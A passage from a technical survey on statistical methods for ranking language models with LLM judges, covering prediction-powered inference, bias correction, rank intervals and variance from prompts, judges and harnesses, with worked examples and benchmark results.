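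Suppose a candidate gives 1,000 answers and people grade 100 of them, finding 62 right and 38 wrong. The judge passes 59 of the right answers and 11 of the wrong ones, or 70% of this sample. It passes 69% of the other 900 answers. Plain PPI estimates the candidate's accuracy as 0.62 + (0.69 − 0.70) = 0.61.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores alone | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
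| 100 human grades alone | 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| Plain PPI (λ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.67) | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.68 |

The judge's scores alone give the narrowest interval, but it is the only one that would miss a true accuracy of 0.60. The last row uses PPI++, a refinement that chooses λ to make the interval as narrow as possible. When the judge is poor, λ is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human grades.

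PPI doesn't require constancy, because each candidate's own sample is used to estimate the judge's error on that candidate. The sample must be random, so that the judge's expected pass rate is the same in the sample and in the remaining answers. Each candidate also needs its own human-graded sample, so ranking 19 candidates with 30 grades each would take 570 human grades.

In simulations for *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), intervals based on the judge's scores alone had very low coverage, except where errors in opposite directions cancelled out. PPI and several related methods had coverage near the nominal level, and PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals.

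### PPI on the same benchmarks

Vossler and colleagues tried PPI on the three benchmarks with answer keys or reference solutions. They treated a random 5% or 10% of the questions as graded and ranked the candidates by the corrected estimates.

| Benchmark | Bayesian, no true grades | PPI, 5% graded | PPI, 10% graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.889 (0.72–0.94) | 0.889 (0.778–1.000) | 0.944 (0.790–1.000) |
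| MMLU-Pro | 1.000 (0.90–1.00) | 0.947 (0.749–1.000) | 1.000 (0.737–0.947) |
| Omni-MATH | 0.737 (0.37–0.79) | 0.895 (0.789–1.000) | 0.895 (0.801–1.000) |

PPI had an advantage mainly on Omni-MATH, where its intervals missed two candidates and the Bayesian ones missed five. Omni-MATH is the only one of the three benchmarks with three score levels, and so the only one where, in theory, judge scores alone may not determine the order. However, its "true" grades also came from the judges, using reference solutions.

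PPI sometimes ordered the candidates less accurately than a simple average of the judges' scores. With 5% of GPQA graded, the PPI ranking had a correlation of 0.773 with the true one, compared with 0.922 for the simple average. The cause is the small number of true grades. On a benchmark of 400 questions, 5% is 20 answers per candidate, and an accuracy estimated from 20 answers alone has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Using the judge's scores reduces this error only partly. If the judge's bias is similar for all candidates, it has little effect on the order, and correcting for it mostly adds noise.

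The raw scores may therefore be better for a single best guess at the ranking, but an evaluator who needs to know how far to trust that ranking should use the true grades. Vossler and colleagues suggest adding true grades to the Bayesian model, which could combine the advantages of both, but they have not tested this.

### Sharing one set of grades between candidates

A cheaper approach is to estimate the judge's error rates once and apply them to every candidate. If the judge passes a share q₁ of right answers and fails a share q₀ of wrong ones, the Rogan–Gladen formula turns its pass rate p into an accuracy:

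θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a judge with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.70, a pass rate of 0.69 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.60. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for such bias-corrected estimates and a way to divide the human grades between types of answer that shortens the intervals.

Using the same error rates for all candidates assumes that the judge's error rates don't differ between candidates, and the formula magnifies violations of this assumption. Suppose the judge fails only 60% of another candidate's wrong answers, and this candidate's accuracy is also 0.60. Its pass rate is then 0.73, from which the formula estimates an accuracy of 0.66. The pass rate is four points higher than it would be under the shared error rates, and the estimated accuracy is six points too high. For a judge with q₀ + q₁ − 1 = 0.2, the same four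 points would make the estimate 20 points too high.

In Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro biology, Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Qwen ahead. Adjusting the verdicts with shared error rates gave Qwen a lead of 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, which excludes Gemma's true lead.

### Newer judges

No study appears to have repeated the coverage test of Vossler and colleagues with newer judges. Fiedler's study comes closest, since it also uses MMLU-Pro and includes Gemma 4 31B as a second judge. On the mathematics questions, this judge was clearly better than Mistral Large, with q₀ + q₁ − 1 at about 0.64 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, compared with 0.40 and 0.52. Even so, its raw verdicts put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 3.8 points, with a 95% interval that excluded a tie, although the two models were practically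 equal.

In biology, the newer judge performed better on both candidates' answers, but its performance was no more even between them. Its values were 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen, a slightly larger gap than Mistral Large's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, even though the two models are from the same family.

PPI++ with separate grades for each candidate correctly put Gemma 3 ahead in biology, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8. Three of its four 95% intervals, from two judges and two amounts of human grading, excluded the true lead. The three misses are probably not independent, because the intervals seem to draw on the same pool of graded answers, and an unrepresentative pool would affect them all. In mathematics, all four intervals contained the true difference. With only two subjects and one pair of candidates, the study is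 too small to measure coverage, but it does show that using a newer judge doesn't eliminate the problem.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often justify using an LLM judge by showing that it agrees well with people on a sample of answers. Arawjo tested this practice by simulating equally good systems and biased judges, then running standard significance tests on the judges' scores. A reliable test at the 5% level should report a difference between equally good systems in 5% of cases.

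For five-point ratings, false-positive rates were highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most measures, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. The rates returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement lowered the false-positive rate, but at a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), the tests still reported a false difference about 37% of the time. PPI-corrected tests stayed near 5% throughout, and so did tests on scores from noisy but unbiased judges.

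A judge that agrees better with people can also report more false differences between candidates. Suppose a judge rates one of two equally good candidates 0.1 points too high on average, and both answer the same 100 questions. If the difference between their scores on a question has a standard deviation of 1 point, a test will report a false difference about 17% of the time. With a less noisy judge that has the same bias but a standard deviation of 0.3, agreement with people improves, but the false difference appears about 92% of the time. This happens because agreement depends mostly on the noise in individual scores, and averaging over questions removes most of that noise but leaves the bias.

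Arawjo also gives a real example with 860 student essays on four topics. On a random sample, the average score of six LLM judges agreed with human raters at a weighted κ of 0.66. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the full set of human scores did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points and slightly underrated those on another. With 30 human grades per topic, the PPI-corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). When the choice of essays to grade was repeated at random 300 times, the test found a significant difference in 5% of the repeats.

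The value of the judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. The formula for the effective number of human grades is

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

where N_lab is the number of answers that people grade and N is the total number of answers. In the PPI example above, ρ² is about 0.49, so the 100 human grades are worth about 179. With ρ² at 0.4, 30 human grades and 300 answers, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 grades. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per condition and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. Any changes to the judge's prompt should be tested on other answers. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the graded sample than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

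### Rank intervals from human comparisons

The same idea works when people compare two answers instead of grading each one. In the experiments in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024), rank intervals based only on a strong LLM judge's comparisons had coverage close to zero, and adding human comparisons improved it.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to platforms that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. These platforms may compare some pairs far more often than others, which can distort the ranking. The paper's method, PP-Rank, weights each vote by one over the probability of choosing that pair, so a vote on a pair with a 2% chance has a weight of 50. It then uses LLM judge predictions on further prompts to make the estimates more precise.

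PP-Rank first computes an interval for the difference in score between every two models, wide enough that, in large samples, all the intervals are right at once with 95% probability. It then counts how many models are clearly better and how many are clearly worse than each model. For example, if two of the other models in a group of five are clearly better than a given model and one is clearly worse, its rank interval runs from 3rd to 4th. All the rank intervals are right whenever all the pairwise intervals are, so in large samples they are also right at once with at least 95% probability. This is a stronger guarantee than 95% coverage for each model separately.

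The guarantee holds even if the judge is biased, but it requires continued human votes. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of collecting human votes on a pair falls to zero, estimates of its win rate no longer converge at the usual rate, unless the judge predicts every vote perfectly. In their synthetic experiments, the method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision, because a good judge lets the platform compare expensive models less often.

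Xu and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't use human votes. They estimate each judge's ability to notice differences in quality together with the quality of the models, and give confidence intervals for both. But a preference that all the judges share, such as one for long answers, would look like quality. The coverage of these intervals therefore depends on the assumption that the judges share no such preference, which can't be tested using their votes alone.

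Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, use uncertainty to decide which comparisons an LLM judge should make. Choosing comparisons by the probability that they will change the order reduced the number needed by about half. Their measures of uncertainty for a whole ranking also helped to identify poor rankings, but these measures are not intervals with known coverage.

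### Intervals for single scores

Human grades can also be used to put an interval around each score a judge gives. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, which measures a judge's errors on a set of human-graded answers to predict how large its errors will be on new ones. In the simplest version, if the judge was within 1.2 points of the human score on 95% of the graded answers, a new score of 3.5 gets an interval from 2.3 to 4.7. With a small adjustment for the size of the graded set, 95% of such intervals will contain the human score, provided the new answers come from the same source as the graded ones.

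This guarantee doesn't carry over to rankings. A ranking depends on average scores, but the interval for a single score stays about as wide however many answers the judge grades. The 95% coverage is also an average over all answers. With two candidates, coverage could be 99% for one and 91% for the other and still meet the guarantee, even if the judge consistently overrated the second candidate.

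### Choosing which answers people should grade

Lail shows that the usual measure of a judge's uncertainty is a poor guide to where to collect expensive human grades. The measure is also high where experts really disagree, and more grades won't settle those disagreements.

Lail's model counts a judge's prediction as a certain number of expert labels and adds the labels already collected. Suppose a prediction counts as five labels. On one item, the judge predicts that experts will split 50–50, and ten labels have already split evenly. On another, it predicts an 80–20 split, and there are no labels yet. The next label is harder to predict for the first item, but that item's expected split is fairly well known, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.13. The standard deviation for the second item is 0.16, so the evaluator would learn more from a new label there.

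Lail tested the method on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. When people labeled the top 10% of items, choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked almost as well, and the small difference could be due to chance. The judge's stated confidence did not help. In a separate test with dice, its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the dice.

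The study measures errors on individual items and does not test rankings. Its advice also conflicts with PPI, which needs a random sample. If people grade only the answers the judge scores with low confidence, the judge will look worse than it is and the correction will be too large. An evaluator can avoid this by giving these answers a higher chance of selection and weighting each grade by the inverse of its selection probability, as PP-Rank does with votes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* likewise recommends checking a random sample with known selection probabilities.

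## Experiments that vary prompts, judges and subject areas

An evaluator who doesn't know which judge or prompt wording to use can try several and measure how much the results differ. The evaluator can then estimate the variance due to these choices from data, as with the variance between questions, instead of needing a prior to represent the uncertainty. Messing calls this framework total evaluation error. It borrows from survey research and from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement that separates the sources of error in test scores.

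### How each source of variance shrinks

In the full experiment, every judge scores every answer several times with every wording of the grading prompt. A mixed model splits each score into an overall mean, a main effect for each factor, an effect for each pair of factors, and leftover noise. A judge's general strictness is a main effect, and any extra strictness toward particular answers is a pair effect.

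Messing treats questions and prompt wordings as random draws, and judges and temperatures (settings for how randomly a language model picks its words) as fixed. For a fixed factor such as judges, the statistical model computes how far the chosen judges lie from their own average. This measures how much the result depends on the panel, not how much all possible judges would vary.

At a single temperature, and without some of the smaller terms, the variance of the average score is

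Var = σ_q²/N + σ_p²/V + σ_j²/M + σ_qj²/(NM) + σ_e²/(NVMR)

Here N is the number of questions, V the number of prompt wordings, M the number of judges and R the number of repeats. The first three variances are between questions, between wordings and between judges. σ_qj² describes judges' disagreement about particular answers, and σ_e² is noise. Increasing any of these numbers shrinks only the terms that have it in their denominator. If the estimand is accuracy on only these questions, the first term drops out.

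Suppose that judges typically differ by 3 percentage points in their average scores and wordings by 2 points, so σ_j² = 0.0009 and σ_p² = 0.0004. Let σ_q² be 0.16, σ_qj² 0.02 and σ_e² 0.04. With one judge, one wording and one attempt, more questions have this effect:

| Questions | Standard error from the ordinary formula | Standard error with prompt and judge variance | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
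|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points | 5.9 points | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.9 points | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.6 points | 20% |

The coverage refers to the average over all such prompts and judges. The prompt and judge terms add up to 0.0013 in every row, so the standard error can't fall below 3.6 points however many questions are used. Using five wordings and three judges on 500 questions would reduce it to 2.7 points, with 7,500 judge calls instead of 10,000.

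Messing ran a similar simulation with a random choice of wording, judge and temperature. Coverage of the ordinary interval fell from 45% with 20 questions to 5% with 2,000. Averaging over several wordings and including their variance raised it to about 52%, and doing the same for judges raised it to about 84%. It reached 95% only when the analysis also covered temperature. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not typical values, because Messing made the three effects equally large to make each step visible.

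### Three judges on a safety benchmark

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether a model's responses cross safety lines on hate speech, self-harm and ten other hazards. Messing took 141 responses from four models and had three LLM judges label each one as safe or unsafe. With five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats, this took 50,760 judge calls. About 94% of the labels were "safe". The variance of the average safety rate split up as follows:

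| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between the judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges' disagreement about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges' different reactions to the prompt wording | 12.4% |
| All other sources | 6.3% |

These are shares of the variance of the average. Noise between repeats is large for a single label but contributes less than 0.5% here because the design averages over so many calls. The general effect of wording contributes a similarly small share.

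Using three judges instead of one cuts the standard error by 38%. Using three judges and three wordings, with no repeats, cuts it by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, but costs nine times as much. The full design costs 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduces the standard error by only another 5%.

Three judges are too few, though, to show how much judges vary in general. If they were random draws from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between judges would run from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. If differences between judges also dominated the error, an interval built from Messing's formula with the usual factor of 1.96 would contain the average over all judges only about 75% of the time. Messing reports coverage of 80% to 90% when a factor such as prompt wording has only about three levels, and recommends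 a bootstrap from the fitted model, which restores coverage to 95%.

A bigger problem with using the 43.8% for a ranking is that it concerns the average safety rate of four models taken together. A judge that labels 3% more of every model's responses as unsafe changes this average but not the order of the models. Messing makes the same point about prompt wordings, whose general effect cancels when the evaluator compares two models. The order can change when a judge is harsher on one candidate than on another, which violates constancy. Messing's model has no separate term for this. It treats each response as an item, so it mixes a judge's bias for or against a candidate with the judge's disagreements about particular responses. An evaluator who wants a ranking should add a term for each combination of candidate and judge.

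### Coverage on Chatbot Arena

Messing tested the corrected intervals on 4,676 human-voted matches from Chatbot Arena. Three judges scored the answers with five prompt wordings, giving 15 combinations. Messing treated the average over all 15 as the true value. With 100 matches, the ordinary 95% interval from a single combination had about the right coverage. With 2,000 matches, its coverage fell to 78%, while the corrected interval's coverage stayed at or above 95%.

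A standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points between the combinations is enough to produce this result, according to a rough calculation that treats each match as a yes-or-no outcome. With 10,000 matches, the same standard deviation would lower coverage to about 50%.

The corrected interval's success is weaker evidence than the ordinary interval's failure. The corrected interval allows for new judges and new wordings, but the test checks only whether it contains the average of the 15 combinations used to compute it. As the number of matches grows, the estimate converges on that average while the interval keeps a minimum width, so coverage is almost certain to rise above 95%. A harder test would be to build the interval from some judges and check it against a separate, larger panel.

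An error that all three judges share is part of the "truth" in this experiment, so no number of matches can reveal it. The human votes provide a partial outside check. Averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner directly. The remaining disagreement includes both the judges' shared errors and real differences of taste between voters.

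The ordinary interval does much better without a judge. On 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, it covered accuracy, as measured by the answer key, 91% to 93% of the time, and the corrected interval did so at least 98% of the time. Messing also compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls. When that number was large, using the calls first for more questions and then for more wordings halved the typical error compared with asking each question three times in the same words.

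The MMLU result depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing left out a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many responses to it ran on and got cut off. If those responses had counted as wrong, prompt effects would have made up 70% of the variance. This kind of prompt effect is a fault in the test, and fixing it is better than widening the interval to account for it.

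### Picking the best of many attempts

Differences between configurations also let developers inflate their scores. According to Messing, Chatbot Arena hosted 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch, and only the top score became public. If 27 variants are equally good, chance alone will put the top score about two standard deviations above their average.

Messing estimates that on the 4,676 matches this trick would gain 45 Elo points with human votes, 56 with one LLM judge and one prompt, and 32 with three judges and five prompts. A lead of 56 points means winning about 58% of matches. The projected gains differ much more at 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard: 10 points with human votes, 41 with one judge and one prompt, and 7 with three judges and five prompts. More votes remove most of the luck in the voting but barely reduce the effect of the judge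 and prompt.

### Agents and the software around them

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 tasks that they carry out by typing commands. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, not uncertainty from the choice of tasks. They separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs in a ranking of 17 models. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials under six harnesses, treating differences between harnesses like differences in prompt wording, and the corrected intervals separated none of the 16 pairs.

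This analysis does include an effect that matters for a ranking, which is that some models do better with one harness and others with another. Messing estimates the standard deviation of this effect at 3.5 points per model. For the difference between two models, the standard deviation is 3.5 × √2, or about 4.9 points. Two models tested under a single harness would therefore need to be almost 10 points apart for a 95% interval to separate them, even with unlimited tasks. Averaging both models' scores over six harnesses would reduce the required gap to about 4 points.

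A long ranking can still be useful when it can't separate neighbours, since they are usually close. A separate analysis, *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, looked at 26 agents on the same benchmark and treated the tasks as a sample. It could not distinguish 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs, and the agents in 5th to 13th place were within five points of each other. But it found a difference in 77% of all 325 pairs. Treating every trial as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

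The same analysis tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with four scaffolds each, and found that scores varied by up to 15 points for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 4 points for Gemini 3 Pro. These spreads include the advantage a good scaffold gives every model, which would cancel out in a comparison where all models used the same scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, switching scaffolds changes results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

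Evaluators can also overlook a factor that affects scores. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks, but changed how strictly the test system enforced each task's limits on computing resources. Under strict limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure, compared with 0.5% without limits, and the model's success rate rose as the limits loosened. An experiment that varied only prompts and harnesses would not have measured this effect.

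### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

These experiments put intervals around scores and differences between scores. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, turn such differences into rank intervals:

1. For every pair of models, subtract one model's scores from the other's, unit by unit. A unit may be a single answer, a prompt wording or a whole subject.
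2. Test whether the average difference is above zero, and run the same test in the other direction.
3. Apply Holm's correction for the number of tests. With K tests at the 5% level, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/K, the next at most 0.05/(K − 1), and so on until one fails.
4. Count the models that are significantly better and significantly worse than the one in question, and work out its rank interval from these counts, as PP-Rank does.

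The correction depends on which kind of coverage the evaluator wants. Marginal coverage is 95% for each model's interval separately. Simultaneous coverage, the stronger guarantee that PP-Rank gives, is 95% for all the intervals at once. For marginal coverage with 15 models, the evaluator applies Holm's correction separately to each model's 14 tests in each direction, at the 2.5% level, so the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0018 to reject any hypothesis. For simultaneous coverage, all 210 tests form one group and the smallest p-value must be at most 0.00024, which makes the intervals wider.

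Someone who reads the whole ranking and then picks the leader needs simultaneous coverage. A model is more likely to come first when random error has helped it, so the leader's interval can miss the true value more than 5% of the time, even if every model's interval has 95% marginal coverage. Vossler and colleagues measured something closer to marginal coverage.

Bootstrap rank intervals can also be too narrow when models are equally good. If ten models are exactly tied, every place from 1st to 10th is a true rank for each of them, so each model's interval should contain all ten. A bootstrap seldom produces such an interval, because a model that came first by luck will rarely come last in the resamples. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap rank intervals had 66% coverage with ties and 98% without. Intervals from pairwise tests had at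 least 98% coverage in both cases, so they are somewhat wider than necessary. Posterior rank intervals also come from sorting the models in each draw, so they probably have the same weakness as bootstrap intervals when many models are nearly tied.

### The same scores with different units

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the tests to 15 models on MMLU. They drew 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and asked each question with 100 wordings of the prompt, which gave 570,000 graded answers per model.

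The average difference between two models is the same whichever unit the evaluator chooses, but its standard error is not. Suppose that one model leads another by 2 percentage points, with the following (invented) standard deviations:

| Unit | Number of units | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | 50 points | 0.07 points | 30 |
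| Prompt wording | 100 | 1 point | 0.1 points | 20 |
| Subject | 57 | 8 points | 1.06 points | 1.9 |

The first two tests leave no doubt about the leader. The third does not pass even the threshold for marginal coverage.

The real data show the same pattern. With single answers as units, each model had only one possible rank, and the result was similar with prompt wordings as units. With subjects as units, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could be fourth. The intervals overlapped because the models' relative performance varies more between subjects than between wordings. The smaller number of subjects does not explain the overlap, since a random selection of 57 wordings still gave narrow intervals.

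Each question appears 100 times in different words, so treating single answers as independent is hard to justify except to describe these particular data. Prompt wordings are a reasonable unit of analysis for someone who cares about these exact questions but not about how a user phrases them. Subjects are the right unit for someone who wants to know which model will be better in a new field.

MMLU's 57 subjects are not a random sample of all subjects. The test that treats subjects as units therefore assumes that new fields will resemble these, which is plausible for another academic subject but much less so for a field like customer service. An evaluator interested only in these 57 subjects could instead treat the questions within each subject as units.

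Neuhof and Benjamini did this for individual subjects. Each subject had 100 questions and 100 wordings, so the number of units was the same either way, but the intervals were wider with questions as units. The tests separated several groups of models in clinical knowledge, while almost all the models were tied in virology.

Very large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore repeated the tests with an indifference margin, under which one model counts as better only if its lead is significantly greater than 2 points. The rank intervals then overlapped for all three choices of unit. The margin is sensible if nobody would choose a model because of a smaller lead, but the evaluator should set it before looking at the results.

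They also suggest removing subjects that don't distinguish between the models. On MMLU, this removed 27 of the 57 subjects. Removing subjects changes the estimand, because the ranking then describes only subjects where the models differ. A buyer who reads it as a ranking for all subjects would overestimate how much the choice of model matters.

### A model's place on the next subject

A ranking by average score may be of little use to someone with one particular task. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini instead predict a model's rank on a new subject. They compute a rank interval for the model on each known subject, sort the best and worst ranks of these intervals separately, and cut off a share of the extremes on each side.

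The MMLU experiment used 47 subjects and cut off about a quarter on each side. The resulting interval is guaranteed only a 45% probability of containing the model's true rank on a new subject. The cut accounts for 50 percentage points of the possible misses, and errors in the subjects' 95% intervals account for the other 5. On the 10 remaining subjects, average coverage was at least 45% for every model, under a strict check that required the new subject's whole rank interval to lie inside the predicted one.

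To guarantee 95% coverage with 47 subjects, the evaluator could not trim either end of the interval. It would have to run from the model's best plausible place on any subject to its worst, which for most models would be a large part of the field. More subjects would not make such intervals shrink towards a single place, because they predict the model's place on one new subject, and its place varies from subject to subject. The guarantee also requires the new subject to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

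Two models can have the same predicted interval for different reasons. On TabArena, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, two leading models had identical intervals. One had wide rank intervals on most datasets, while the other had narrow ones on some datasets and wide ones on others. The second model performed especially consistently on problems that required predicting a number. That is a reason to prefer it for such problems, but the overall interval doesn't show it.

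### Mixed models in the NIST report

The choice of prompts, questions or subjects as units refines NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (MMLU questions in several languages). The usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

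The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. When their assumptions hold, these models give similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. They can also help find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Either people and language models find different questions hard, or the labels are unreliable.

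The statistical models also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. NIST reports that a group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on tables of penguins and one on logical fallacies. The language models answered the same question more consistently across repeated attempts on the penguin task than on the fallacies task, but their scores differed more between questions. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has more reason to add questions, rather than repeat them, on the penguin task than on the fallacies task.

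### What experiments and priors can each reach

A mixed model already contains something like a prior. Treating question difficulties as random means assuming that they come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimating its width from the data. This works well with hundreds of questions, but three judges provide so little information about the width of the distribution for judges that a Bayesian would want a prior on that width too.

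Experiments and priors on a judge's errors are useful for different kinds of doubt:

| Approach | What it needs | Doubts it can address | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying prompts and judges | Several versions, run on the same answers | How far the versions differ | Errors that all versions share |
| Tests across subjects | Many subjects and correct grades | Whether a lead would hold in similar new subjects | Wrong grades, and subjects unlike the old ones |
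| A prior on judges' errors | A defensible range of errors | Shared errors, if the prior allows for them | Errors that the prior excludes |
| Human grades | A random sample of each candidate's answers | Errors shared by all judges | Mistakes in the human standard |

An experiment that varies the judge detects only the differences between judges, which is a serious limitation because LLM judges make many of the same mistakes. Suppose that each judge's error in comparing two candidates has a variance of 1, of which 0.56 is common to all judges. (Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 between strong judges' errors on single answers, so this figure is only an illustration.) The average of three judges then has an error variance of 0.56 + 0.44/3, or about 0.71, but the experiment would estimate it as 0.44/3, or about 0.15. The resulting interval would be less than half as wide as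 it should be and would have about 63% coverage instead of 95%. Adding judges would make the coverage worse, just as adding questions does with a single judge.

A prior can include the shared error, but someone has to decide how large that error might be, for example by choosing the constancy setting ω in the model of Vossler and colleagues. An experiment in which several judges score all the candidates could help with that choice. The evaluator could measure how much the judges disagree about each candidate, after adjusting for how strict each judge is overall, and rule out values of ω too small to produce that much disagreement. The scores would not set an upper limit on ω, because a bias shared by all the judges could be any size without making them disagree.
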